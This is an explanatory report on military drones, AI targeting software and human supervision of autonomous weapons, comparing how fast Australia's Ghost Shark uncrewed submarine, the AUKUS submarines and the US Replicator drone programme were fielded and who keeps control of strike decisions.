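# Autonomous drones, AI surveillance and human supervision: how fast they can be fielded and who stays in control

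## What these systems are, and how speed and human control are measured

Military drones, surveillance software and partly autonomous weapons automate some of the work that soldiers used to do: flying, watching, sorting sensor data and, in some cases, choosing targets. Most of these systems are small and cheap compared with large platforms, which are crewed submarines, warships and aircraft that are expensive, built in small numbers and kept in service for decades. Large platforms arrive slowly. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2026 that the Pentagon's major programmes now take more than twelve years on average to deliver a capability. Armed forces expect to have the newer systems in months or a few years.

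It is hard to establish how long it takes before soldiers can actually use these systems and who decides when the systems kill. Much of the difficulty is that "delivered" and "human in the loop" can each mean several different things.

### Drones, software and supervised weapons

A drone is a vehicle with no crew aboard. The simplest example is the first-person-view drone used in the war in Ukraine, a small aircraft carrying explosives. Its pilot wears goggles that show the camera's view and flies the drone into the target. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of that war, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many are attritable, meaning cheap enough for a commander to accept losing them. They do not save much labour, though. By CSIS's count, a typical strike takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone,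 someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander who makes the decision.

Ukraine's Delta surveillance software began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew up to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It now combines drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensor readings and reports that civilians send through a chatbot into one shared picture. Software that combines surveillance data in this way and then proposes targets to people is targeting software. It carries no explosives, and specialists disagree about whether to call it a weapon. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn say it is not one, because people decide whether to act on the recommendation and then pass the target to someone who operates a weapon.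 Writers for CSIS want the term to cover any software that can select targets and direct force without further human intervention. The two sides are partly discussing different software, since the first describes programs that only recommend targets, but changing one setting can be enough to let such a program direct force itself.

Supervised weapons are the oldest of these systems. The US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a shipborne gun fielded in the 1980s, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it faster than any human could. The crew switches it on, watches, and can shut it off. While it runs by itself, it is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, because once activated it selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. The Pentagon's legal wording is close to that. Limited autonomous weapons have therefore existed for about forty years, and they are common. Scharre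 and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had supervised defensive systems in service or in development.

### The steps of an attack

American forces divide an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* names them find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" and "target" have narrower meanings there than in everyday speech, so the table puts plainer words beside the official names.

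| Step | What has to happen | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice something that might be a target | Scan video, radar and radio signals and flag what stands out |
| Identify ("fix") | Confirm what it is and exactly where it is | Compare it with known types; combine several sensors |
| Track | Keep hold of it until the strike | Follow it from frame to frame |
| Decide ("target") | Check legal and command limits, choose a weapon, obtain approval | Rank the available weapons, estimate damage nearby, or approve, if people allow it |
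| Strike ("engage") | Pass the order and hit the target | Steer the weapon, time the detonation |
| Assess | Find out whether the strike worked | Compare images from before and after |

A machine can do something useful in every row. Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, goes through a similar list in Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, which builds on *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, a study of ways to use AI in each of the six steps. Crifasi would have software recognize targets, match weapons to them and do much of the damage estimate. People would still check that an attack follows the rules of engagement, is militarily necessary and is not likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Some methods are legally unsuitable because a commander has to be able to justify an attack. Random forests, which pool the votes of many small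 decision trees, could not provide reasons for the targets they recommended.

Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, drew a simpler distinction for Task & Purpose, a military news site, between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. In the table, the machine takes control in the fourth row. A drone that finds, identifies and tracks a truck by itself and then waits still leaves the decision to a person.

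The decide step, in the fourth row, also takes much of the time. According to the Air Force, it can be the longest of the six steps because staff have to check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement, the law and the likely damage before anyone approves a strike. Detailed planning for a strike known about in advance generally starts 72 hours ahead. For a target that turns up unexpectedly, the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes. According to the doctrine, compressing the cycle raises the risk of mistakes because there is less time to coordinate. Software that speeds up finding and tracking does not by itself shorten approval, so approval becomes a larger share of the total time. A commander in a hurry could understandably start to see it as the bottleneck.

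### Who can start a strike and who can stop it

People who debate control usually describe an attack as a loop and classify systems by the human's place in it. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval for each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop the attack after launch or activation. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used these categories early on, and CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) gave diplomats much the same ones.

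The three levels of human control differ in what happens if the operator falls asleep. With a human in the loop, the system does not attack, because it needs the operator's approval. With a human on the loop, the attack goes ahead because nobody is awake to stop it. With the human out of the loop, the attack goes ahead whether or not the operator is awake.

Whether a weapon has a human in the loop depends on which decision the loop covers. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI and ethics, gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot picks out a hostile aircraft on radar and fires; the missile then flies to a patch of sky, switches on its own radar and works out its own interception. The pilot is in the loop if it covers the launch, but not if it covers only the missile's final approach. Scharre and Horowitz apply the term to the choice of the specific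 target, which is the most useful approach. By that rule the AMRAAM has a human in the loop. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War did too, because a submariner picked the ship, although the torpedo steered itself towards propeller noise. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area, finds a target and destroys itself by striking it. It has no human in the loop, because whoever launches it knows that it will attack enemy radars in a certain area but not which ones.

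The labels describe what a person is permitted to do, which may differ from what that person can do in practice. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* points out that a supervisor on the loop may be distracted, dead or overwhelmed with data, so the arrangement allows human control but doesn't guarantee it. Scharre and Horowitz concede that a supervisor may be too late to prevent the first wrong shot, but still in time to prevent later ones. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision is very limited. Requiring human approval is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An operator who approves everything on the screen still counts as in the loop, but contributes almost nothing.

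One weapon can also move between the categories, sometimes because its operator changes a setting. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox on a system that can run with a human in, on or out of the loop, depending on the operator's preference. On a quiet day, a ship's gun might be set to fire only with human approval, and during a raid the crew might let it fire without approval. Describing such a weapon properly requires knowing how its crew had set it at the time.

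In other cases the cause is a broken radio link. Suppose an operator is watching a drone's video and has to approve any attack, and the enemy begins jamming, which means transmitting radio noise to cut the drone off from its operator or from satellite navigation. The drone's response depends on what its designers chose months earlier. It might crash or fly home. It might continue towards a vehicle the operator had already marked, using terminal guidance, the onboard software that steers it through the last part of its flight. In that case a person still chose the target but can no longer call off the strike. Or it might search for something else to hit, which leaves the human out of the loop even if the drone was advertised as keeping one in it. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* raised this problem about Taranis, a British uncrewed aircraft. It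 was unclear whether Taranis would circle and wait for its signal or return to base, or what it would do if someone attacked it in the meantime.

### The case for more autonomy

Jamming is the most common reason given for autonomy in Ukraine. Most drones depend on a continuous link to a person, and CSIS says most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course without it. But CNAS noted in 2015 that a drone with no link can still strike a fixed target that a person approved beforehand, and that approving a new target takes only about as much bandwidth as a 1990s dial-up modem provided. Jamming therefore makes autonomy necessary only for drones that must hunt moving targets, or defend themselves, with no link at all.

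Operators are also in short supply. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and at three to six people per strike, staffing them all quickly becomes impossible. If one person could supervise several drones, the same brigade could fly many more. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes fatigue, distress and overload among drone pilots, which slow their reactions and worsen their decisions. Much of this supports automating flying and navigation, which would free people without letting the machine choose targets.

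The speed of attack is the longest-established argument for autonomous weapons. A crew that had to approve each shot against a salvo of missiles would lose the ship, so many countries accepted supervised autonomous weapons decades ago with little controversy. However, those weapons defend bases and vehicles against incoming objects, and the crew is close enough to shut them off. Extending the argument to attacks on people or vehicles requires further justification, which is often rivalry between states. CNAS listed the fear that others might build autonomous weapons as a separate motive. Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* says more bluntly that states will use such weapons if they think their survival depends on them.

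### The case for human control

Machines make mistakes that a person might catch. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouched by a road, who could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Software compares the pixels with patterns it has learned, whereas a soldier can weigh behaviour and context. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few sources of confusion, but rejects them for close combat on the ground. The article is unusual because the error it describes was human. Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all supported the same conclusion. Ramos authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software that could flag contradictions might have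 changed the outcome, but still wants a person to make the decision. The same story could also be read as evidence that people under fire are a weak safeguard.

Legal arguments about autonomous weapons start from the law of war, which binds people and assigns precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack" (quoted in McFarland, *Minimum levels of human intervention*). McFarland adds that this law contains very little about how anyone must control a weapon. Lawyers therefore have to infer the limits on autonomy from general rules. Human Rights Watch infers a ban. It argues that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that after an unlawful killing there would be nobody suitable to punish, because the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could each plausibly blame someone else. The Lieber Institute's article treats future reliance on autonomy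 in combat as lawful. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that American policy does not require a human in the loop either, although some officials keep saying that it does.

Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict even if every weapon works as designed. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes, after an automated sale set off high-speed trading programs faster than anyone could intervene. CNAS warned that a "flash war" could start the same way, with two countries' weapons reacting to each other, neither side having seen the other's code, and the fighting spreading before leaders hear of it. People can slow escalation. The Lieber Institute cites a Russian officer who narrowly averted a nuclear launch during the Cold War by refusing to act. That is only one case, and autonomous weapons have not yet started a war, so the argument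 rests more on analogy than on experience.

### Four measures of speed

Fielding means delivering a system to units that are trained and supplied to use it. A signed contract is not fielding, and neither is a prototype at an air show. Even with that settled, "how fast was it?" can mean at least four things:

- the time from the start of the programme to the first delivery;
- the time from the first delivery to large numbers;
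- the time from delivery to competent use, when a unit has the training, spare parts and habits to fight with the system;
- the update cycle, which is the time from a problem in the field to a working change in the equipment or software.

An invented programme shows how much these measures of speed can differ. A defence ministry approves a small strike drone in January and receives the first 200 eight months later, in September. The army wants 20,000, and the factory makes 300 a month, so the rest will take another five and a half years. The first battalion gets its drones in September, but the instructors and spare batteries don't arrive until the following March, so fielding takes fourteen months. In May the enemy starts jamming the control frequency. The manufacturer has a new radio ready in three weeks, but the contract requires new acceptance tests, and the battalion doesn't receive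 the radio until October. If the enemy switches frequencies every two months, the radio is already out of date when it arrives. The minister can truthfully announce a drone in eight months, but by that October the battalion has had useful drones for only about two months, from March until the jamming began in May.

Counting units produced can make a troubled programme look successful. Nearly 10,000 units were produced of the first two versions of the US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a headset for soldiers. They do not meet soldiers' needs, and GAO reported in 2026 that they will go into storage, with some perhaps used for testing. The Pentagon's faster purchasing routes, for rapid prototyping and rapid fielding, aim to finish within five years, but GAO found that some programmes had entered them with technology that needed longer.

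The update cycle may matter most in a long war, though it gets the least attention in procurement statistics. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as common knowledge that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries can keep up with. The paper is about legal weapons reviews, and the time they take is also part of the update cycle. States should review modified weapons as well as new ones, so a change to how a drone picks its targets may need legal review in addition to engineering work.

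Each of these systems can be assessed by what made fielding fast or slow, and on which of the four measures, and by what the human could know and do in the time available. Judging human control requires knowing what was on the screen, how many seconds or minutes the person had, whether the setting or the radio link left any way to intervene, and what would have happened if the person had done nothing.

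## Australia: an uncrewed submarine and the AUKUS submarines

Australia is buying two kinds of submarine at once. The American arms company Anduril developed Ghost Shark, an uncrewed submarine that fits inside a shipping container, with the Royal Australian Navy and government scientists. Australia also plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with crews of more than a hundred under AUKUS, its pact with the United Kingdom and the United States. The two programmes started eight months apart and serve the same navy, so comparing them is an unusually direct test of whether small systems arrive sooner than large platforms. Ghost Shark has arrived much sooner, but it does a different and smaller job.

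### The two programmes side by side

Ghost Shark began in May 2022 with a contract for three prototypes within three years, according to Naval Today's *Australia investing $1.7 billion to acquire new fleet of Ghost Shark XL* (2025). The first arrived in April 2024 and the other two before June 2025. The production contract followed in August 2025, according to Willett's *New payloads take Australian navy to next milestone in uncrewed system development* (2026), although the government did not announce it until 10 September. The contract is worth A$1.7 billion over five years and covers new vehicles, maintenance and further development, according to the Defence Ministers' *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025).

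The number of vehicles is secret. In Defence Ministers' *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025), Richard Marles, the defence minister, would say only that there will be "dozens". That means at least 24, so each Ghost Shark costs at most about A$71 million, including upkeep and development.

The three AUKUS governments announced their pact in September 2021 and published a submarine plan in March 2023. Australia would first buy three Virginia-class submarines from the United States, with an option to buy two more. It would then build a new class, SSN-AUKUS, in Adelaide, to a British design that uses American technology. Australia's cost estimate covers spending to the mid-2050s and includes shipyards, a base and training, so dividing it by the number of submarines would overstate the price of each.

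| | Ghost Shark | AUKUS submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2022 | September 2021 |
| First example | Prototype in April 2024, production vehicle in January 2026 | American-built boat due in the early 2030s, Australian-built boat in the early 2040s |
| Production contract | August or September 2025 | British contracts for design and early parts in October 2023; the Virginias come from the US Navy's fleet and orders |
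| Cost | A$1.7 billion over five years, after about A$140 million of development | A$268–368 billion to the mid-2050s |
| Number | "Dozens" | Eight planned: three Virginia-class, five SSN-AUKUS |
| Late 2026 | Vehicles reaching the navy, payloads on exercise | No Australian boat yet |

Ghost Shark took three years and eight months to go from its first contract to its first production vehicle. Australia's first nuclear submarine will take about a decade if the plan holds, and it will probably have already served in the US Navy. The first one built in Adelaide will take about twenty years.

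Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, gave a much shorter time for Ghost Shark. He told reporters that the first vehicle would arrive three months after the contract (Defence Ministers, *Ghost Shark and AUKUS*, 2025). The published dates suggest four or five months. Neither figure is very informative, because Anduril had already built the factory when it signed the contract.

The navy has received Ghost Shark vehicles, but the public evidence does not show whether it has fielded them, in the sense of having trained and supplied units that can use them. Conroy said in October 2026 that vehicles were reaching the navy "at an increasing rate" (quoted in Luck, 2026, *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities*), but he gave no number. The navy has set up a Maritime Autonomous Systems Unit with its own control centre and deployable teams, and Army Recognition lists developing doctrine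 among the unit's jobs. The first production vehicle went to the navy for testing and acceptance. Ghost Fleet Journal, an anonymous naval newsletter, rightly warns against treating that as readiness for operations (2026, *Australia’s Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential*).

Conroy also said in October 2025 that AUKUS had hit "every single milestone". He gave the example of the American submarine USS Vermont, which had just arrived in Western Australia for maintenance. Such visits teach Australians to look after nuclear submarines, but they don't show whether the United States will have any to spare. American boats are due to operate from the same base in rotation while Australia waits for its own. *Pat Conroy's Bizarre US Submarine Backflip* (2026), a press release by the opposition senator James Paterson, quotes Conroy as saying in July 2026 that this rotation would end in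 the early 2030s. Conroy withdrew the comment within a day and said the arrangement could be renewed, which would give Australia some cover if its own boats came late.

### Why large platforms are slow

The AUKUS timetable is fairly ordinary by American standards. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) gives an average of more than twelve years for major programmes of every kind to reach an initial capability, and that average rose again this year. The Cipher Brief quotes GAO as calling this the "expected" time, so the figure is partly a forecast and includes programmes that have yet to deliver anything. GAO takes the continuing delays as a sign that schedules have been too optimistic, so the real average may well turn out to be longer.

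Some of the delay comes from having to decide so much in advance. A navy keeps a submarine for about thirty years and has to settle the size of the hull, the reactor and the weapons before construction starts. Moving a bulkhead afterwards means rerouting the pipes and cables that pass through it and recalculating the boat's balance. Designers therefore try to anticipate everything, which takes years, and some of the electronics they chose are out of date by the time the boat is launched.

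Crew safety adds more time. After the American submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy created a certification system that still governs its submarines. Builders have to document the material and workmanship of the parts that keep the sea out, down to individual welds and valves. This is slow, but crews have good reason not to want it rushed.

A submarine's reactor needs specialist inspectors and suppliers, as well as workers with qualifications that ordinary shipbuilders lack. Australia has no nuclear power stations to recruit these workers from, and has been sending sailors and tradespeople to American and British schools and shipyards. An engineer with no nuclear experience needs years of training before supervising a reactor at sea.

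Only two American shipyards build nuclear submarines, and both are also working on a new class of ballistic missile submarine that the US Navy puts first. In 2025 they built about 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year. The US Navy has said it needs about 2.33 a year to supply Australia without shrinking its own fleet. More funding raises production only gradually, because the yards have to train new welders first. Washington is still trying to raise the rate, according to eNCA's *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (2026), and in October 2026 the US Navy awarded a $2.9 billion contract for Virginia components to Anduril, the maker of Ghost Shark. Anduril also plans to build a submarine shipyard in the United States, so it evidently doesn't expect crewed submarines to disappear soon.

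Testing comes last and has to happen in order, because skipping ahead would endanger the crew. The yard tests each system at the dockside, starts the reactor, takes the boat to sea, and makes a shallow dive followed by a deep one. A fault found on the deep dive can send the boat back to the dock and delay the later tests.

### What made Ghost Shark faster

Leaving out the crew removed most of these problems. Ghost Shark needs no air supply, bunks or escape hatches. Most of its hull fills with water, and sealed sections protect the equipment that must stay dry, according to Army Recognition's *Australia increases presence in Indo-Pacific seas with $1.7bn Ghost Shark autonomous submarines*. If a prototype sinks, the programme loses only money and some time, so engineers could put an early version in the water and learn from it. Tanya Monro, Australia's chief defence scientist, credited this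 early testing with "rapid learning and iteration" when the first prototype appeared, as quoted in Naval News' *Anduril’s Ghost Shark XLAUV Debuts in Australia*.

The company and the government also spent money before they had to. At the contract launch, David Goodrich, who runs Anduril's Australian business, thanked its board for agreeing to build the factory "long before we signed the contract". In August 2024 the government put in another A$20.1 million alongside Anduril, according to ASCA, the defence department's innovation agency. It also signed an early works contract for Anduril to build the production facility, according to Majumdar's *Australia expedites development of Ghost Shark XL-AUV*. The ministers say that the government itself had already invested about A$140 million in development since 2022, while Anduril (2025) gives the same figure for the whole co-development contract.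 Either way, at most a few hundred million dollars was at stake, and no government could build a nuclear shipyard this way, before deciding whether to order submarines.

Cowan notes in *Anduril Australia set to deliver first Ghost Shark AUV* that Ghost Shark derives from Anduril's Dive-XL, which Seapower calls its "commercial baseline". Anduril had bought the firm behind the Dive vehicles a few months before the Australian contract, so counting from May 2022 leaves out some of the work. Official start dates for large platforms also usually come after years of research on engines and sensors, so the comparison still holds, but Ghost Shark did not go "from an idea", in Goodrich's words, to a fleet order in three years.

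The navy also agreed to buy a vehicle that was still changing. The production contract pays for continued development, and the government first showed the payloads nine months after the first production vehicle was complete. Admiral Mark Hammond, then chief of the navy, said crewed submarines should serve for thirty years but the first Ghost Shark would not. A design mistake matters less in a vehicle with a short life, because the next batch can correct it. But a fleet built this way contains several versions, and each may need its own spare parts and manuals. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the corrections are going. At the contract launch, a reporter asked Marles whether past problems with the vehicle's stealth, speed and range had been fixed, and Marles answered "Yes" without elaborating.

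A programme with all these advantages can still run late. The US Navy's Orca is also a very large uncrewed submarine based on a vehicle Boeing had already built. Boeing won the construction contract in February 2019 and delivered the first Orca in December 2023. In 2022 congressional auditors found the programme at least three years late and 64 percent over its original cost estimate. A fast purchasing route doesn't solve the problem by itself. Executive Gov reports that nearly half of the 40 American programmes that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. Australia seems to have done better by getting the vehicle and the factory working before it promised the navy a fleet.

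### What an uncrewed submarine can do

The government has approved three payloads after secret trials: up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, and Anduril's Altius drones, which can scout or attack. *Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine Shown Launching Aerial Drones For The First Time* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes a video showing a 12-tube launcher and two masts that the vehicle can raise. According to Willett, surveillance was the original priority, and the extra space in Ghost Shark made strike missions possible.

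For all of these jobs, people can plan most of the mission before the vehicle leaves. It can travel to a known place and listen, lay mines at chosen positions, or leave supplies for a team to collect later. It can also wait in places where an admiral would hesitate to send sixty or a hundred sailors. Nearly all the public information about how well it does these jobs comes from Anduril or the government that bought it.

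Its payload is small compared with that of a Virginia, which carries about three dozen torpedoes and cruise missiles. An Altius-600 is light enough for one person to lift. A few might disable a radar, but they are unlikely to sink a warship. A mine could sink one, but only if the warship came close to it.

Ghost Shark's endurance is also limited. Officials will say only that it can go "a very, very long way". It runs on batteries, and the power needed to push a vehicle through water grows roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling its speed drains the battery about eight times as fast and cuts its range to about a quarter. A nuclear submarine can keep up a high speed for months and usually has to return because its crew is running out of food. Ghost Shark could plausibly wait in a strait for an enemy fleet, but it could not chase one across the Pacific.

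It is less clear whether Ghost Shark can hunt other submarines. When asked if it could find or sink them, Marles declined to answer directly and told reporters to read the words "surveillance" and "strike" to their fullest extent. A quiet vehicle with good sensors might detect a submarine that passes nearby. Following it for days is harder, because the submarine can speed up, turn, or hide among other ships, and the vehicle has to keep identifying the sounds it picks up.

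### Replacing submarines or adding to them

The argument for replacement starts with price. A new Virginia costs more than US$4 billion, which would pay for nearly 80 Ghost Sharks at A$71 million each. Navies can usually keep about a third of their submarines at sea, so a fleet of eight would have two or three on patrol. Losing one would be a national disaster, while losing one of 80 Ghost Sharks would be an ordinary wartime loss. An enemy would also have more places to watch because, as Conroy often points out, any shipping container on an Australian wharf could hold a Ghost Shark. Ghost Shark is available years before the first Virginia, and the navy, which is short of people, doesn't need to crew it.

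Some people add that better sensors may eventually make large submarines easy to find, which would make it a mistake to put so much money and so many lives into each one. When a reporter asked Marles whether Ghost Shark was a hedge against that, he answered that Australia would still need a long-range crewed submarine. Hammond, a submariner, had been hearing predictions of transparent oceans for 31 years and saw little change. That is a fair reason to doubt any particular breakthrough, but the AUKUS boats will have to stay hidden into the second half of the century.

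Officials say the two fleets complement each other. According to Defence Connect's *2026 National Defence Strategy*, Australia's 2026 defence strategy treats uncrewed undersea systems as a force multiplier for crewed ones and sets aside A$4.8–5.8 billion for them over the decade. Ministers have staked a great deal on AUKUS and are unlikely to describe their own drone as its rival, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives. Even eighty battery-powered vehicles can't replace one submarine that can cross an ocean at speed, shadow a fleet and fire cruise missiles. Ghost Fleet Journal points out that people still have to prepare, maintain and recover each vehicle, and that a ready payload is useless while its carrier is under repair. A shortage of technicians would therefore limit how many Ghost Sharks Australia could operate, however many it owned.

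Advocates of replacement can reply that Australia could buy fewer than eight nuclear submarines. The case for the last few is much less clear than the case for having any, because the same money could buy hundreds of uncrewed vehicles. If small vehicles take over minelaying and routine surveillance, a smaller crewed fleet could concentrate on the missions that need it. Even Hammond, when a reporter asked whether the fleet would become mostly uncrewed, said that the advantages of scale would push it in that direction.

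For the next few years, the argument over replacing nuclear submarines is partly theoretical, because Australia has none. Ghost Shark will work alongside six ageing diesel-electric Collins-class boats. The submarines that smaller uncrewed vehicles might plausibly replace are the five SSN-AUKUS boats, because the navy will have had fifteen years of experience with such vehicles by the early 2040s. But much of the money for the shipyard will already have been spent by then.

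### Who decides when radio does not reach

Sea water absorbs radio waves. Very low frequencies penetrate some tens of metres and can carry short orders to a submarine, but the submarine can't reply the same way. Sound travels much further, but it carries little data and may reveal the sender. To exchange more data, Ghost Shark has to come close to the surface and raise a mast, which makes it easier to find.

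Crewed submarines also operate out of contact, but each has a captain aboard, so a person is still in the loop. At a press conference in August, Hammond, by then chief of the defence force, said that AI lets Ghost Shark "behave much like a crewed submarine" and put the safety of mariners first (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). This seems to refer to navigation and collision avoidance, and it leaves open who would approve an attack. When asked about an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, Hammond said the decision was the government's. When asked whether Australia would have to follow if its enemies took humans out of the loop, he talked about the value of allies.

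Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales, doubts that requiring a human in the loop would solve the problem. The human would need a reliable link to the weapon, and with such a link "you might just as well use a remotely piloted system", Baker says in Sian Powell's *Australia invests billions in AI ‘killer drones’ while resisting global ban*. Baker is right that the requirement is meaningless without a link, but the link need not be continuous. A vehicle could navigate by itself for a week, then raise its mast for a few minutes so that a human could decide whether to authorize an attack. It would be impossible to steer the vehicle remotely for that week. But the vehicle would have to expose itself near its target, probably just when the enemy was looking for it.

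The payload also affects how much human control is practical. Ghost Shark presumably has to be at or near the surface to launch its drones, so the navy could require approval for each launch, and the vehicle might send the request through its masts. A person can choose where to lay mines, but an armed mine then waits, perhaps for weeks, and explodes when a ship sets it off, with nobody able to approve or stop the attack. Navies accepted this more than a century ago. With an uncrewed minelayer, the last human decision could come even earlier, before the vehicle leaves port. *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (Arthur, 2026) describes officials as "furtive" about how they will use Ghost Shark. They have not made clear publicly whether it needs fresh permission before it releases a mine, or what it does if it asks and gets no reply.

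## The United States: from Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States has tried to field thousands of drones quickly, as Australia did with a few dozen uncrewed submarines. In August 2023 the Pentagon began Replicator, a programme to field cheap autonomous systems within two years. The Pentagon has since moved that work to a new office, started buying small drones through flying competitions, copied an Iranian attack drone and announced a military command for autonomous warfare. Officials now get the first drones to units faster, but they have found it harder to deliver large numbers and train crews.

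### Replicator's first two years

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023, promising "multiple thousands" of attritable (cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon wanted large numbers of these systems to counter China, which can build ships and missiles faster than the United States. Cheap drones can also make an enemy spend more on shooting them down than they cost to buy.

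Replicator mostly sped up other organizations' purchases. The armed services bought most of the drones, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, coordinated the work, and Hicks met service leaders every quarter to clear obstacles. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) describes how this saved time. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and one of the services confirm in turn that the forces need a weapon, and officials then choose a product, which may take one or two years in all. Replicator's staff put all these people on one secure call. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement. Units received the first of them in late spring 2024, and by August some had finished training on their new equipment.

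Nine months from start to first delivery, the first of the four measures of speed, is very good. Some of the products already existed, which helped. The first group included AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that Ukraine was already using. Later choices included two scouting drones (Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100) and Anduril's Altius-600, which is also a Ghost Shark payload.

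The drones did not arrive in large numbers on time. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. This widely repeated figure rests on one former official, T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme at DIU. Allen said in a public discussion linked in the report, Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), that the programme had delivered "hundreds" by the time Allen left, a couple of months before the deadline. The Pentagon keeps the real total secret, and its spokespeople gave DefenseScoop (2025) no update when the two years ran out. More drones surely arrived in July and August, but a jump from hundreds to multiple thousands in two months would have been remarkable, and officials would have had good reason to mention it.

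Allen counted the programme as a success anyway, because thousands more drones were under contract and still in production, but nobody could have used those drones in a war that August. Hicks and Sherman suggest that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since then, though they left government in January 2025 and admit they can't be sure.

Supporters also argue that Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys things. DIU's preferred method, the commercial solutions opening, starts with a description of a problem and lets companies propose products, whereas an ordinary purchase starts with a long specification. The navy used it to buy uncrewed boats and the software that lets them work together. By November 2024 officials had considered more than 500 firms for Replicator and given contracts to over 30, three quarters of which were not traditional defence contractors. According to Allen, the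 services had become comfortable using the method in their own drone programmes. Everyone quoted here helped to run Replicator, so their praise deserves some scepticism, but the later American programmes rely heavily on the same kind of company.

The method did not make every purchase quick. In September 2024, Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, chose protection against small drones as the focus of a second round, Replicator 2. The Pentagon announced the first purchase under it in January 2026, more than fifteen months later.

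### Why Replicator fell short

Hicks announced the target before anyone had chosen the drones. Aditi Kumar, then DIU's second-in-command, said at Brookings that the team deliberately mixed products that were ready for mass production with riskier ones from new firms. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, found that some systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when selected. The Pentagon wanted to build up new suppliers, a sensible aim that conflicted with its promise to deliver thousands of drones in two years.

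Even a finished drone could be unsuited to the Pacific. The Switchblade 600 flies about 40 kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The drone's operators would have to launch it from Taiwan or carry it most of the way by ship or aircraft. The Congressional Research Service says Congress should ask about the systems' range and performance in bad weather, among other things.

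Production grew slowly because it started from so little. Kumar recalled that factories were still making Switchblade 600s in single digits when Replicator began. He put the going rate for American drones at $150,000 to $200,000 each, compared with the $10,000 to $50,000 the Pentagon now aims for. Replicator had about $1 billion over two years, enough for 5,000 to 6,700 drones at the old prices, but that money also had to cover software and testing. The program could afford its target, but had little room for mistakes.

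Suppliers further down the chain also had problems. Allen's team spent a lot of time on batteries, which determine how long a drone can loiter, and found that many American suppliers depend on minerals processed in China and Malaysia. Industry sources told The Washington Times (2025) that wildfires in California may also have delayed some factories. Kumar thought Replicator's orders were too small to show how the supply chain would handle orders for hundreds of thousands of drones.

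Software took longer than the planners expected. Drones from different companies usually come with their own control stations, radios and message formats. A commander with five makes of drone may need five screens and five operators, who tell each other what they see. To send a mixed group against one target, software has to translate between the makes, divide up the work and reassign it when the enemy shoots a drone down. Kumar conceded that the team concentrated on hardware after Hicks's speech, although "the real challenge ended up being on the software side". Allen's colleagues spent about six months just gathering test data that the Pentagon kept in separate places. DIU named seven companies to write the coordinating software in November 2024, fifteen months into Replicator's 24. In August 2025 Kumar still thought that running 30 or more drones together was much harder than running fewer.

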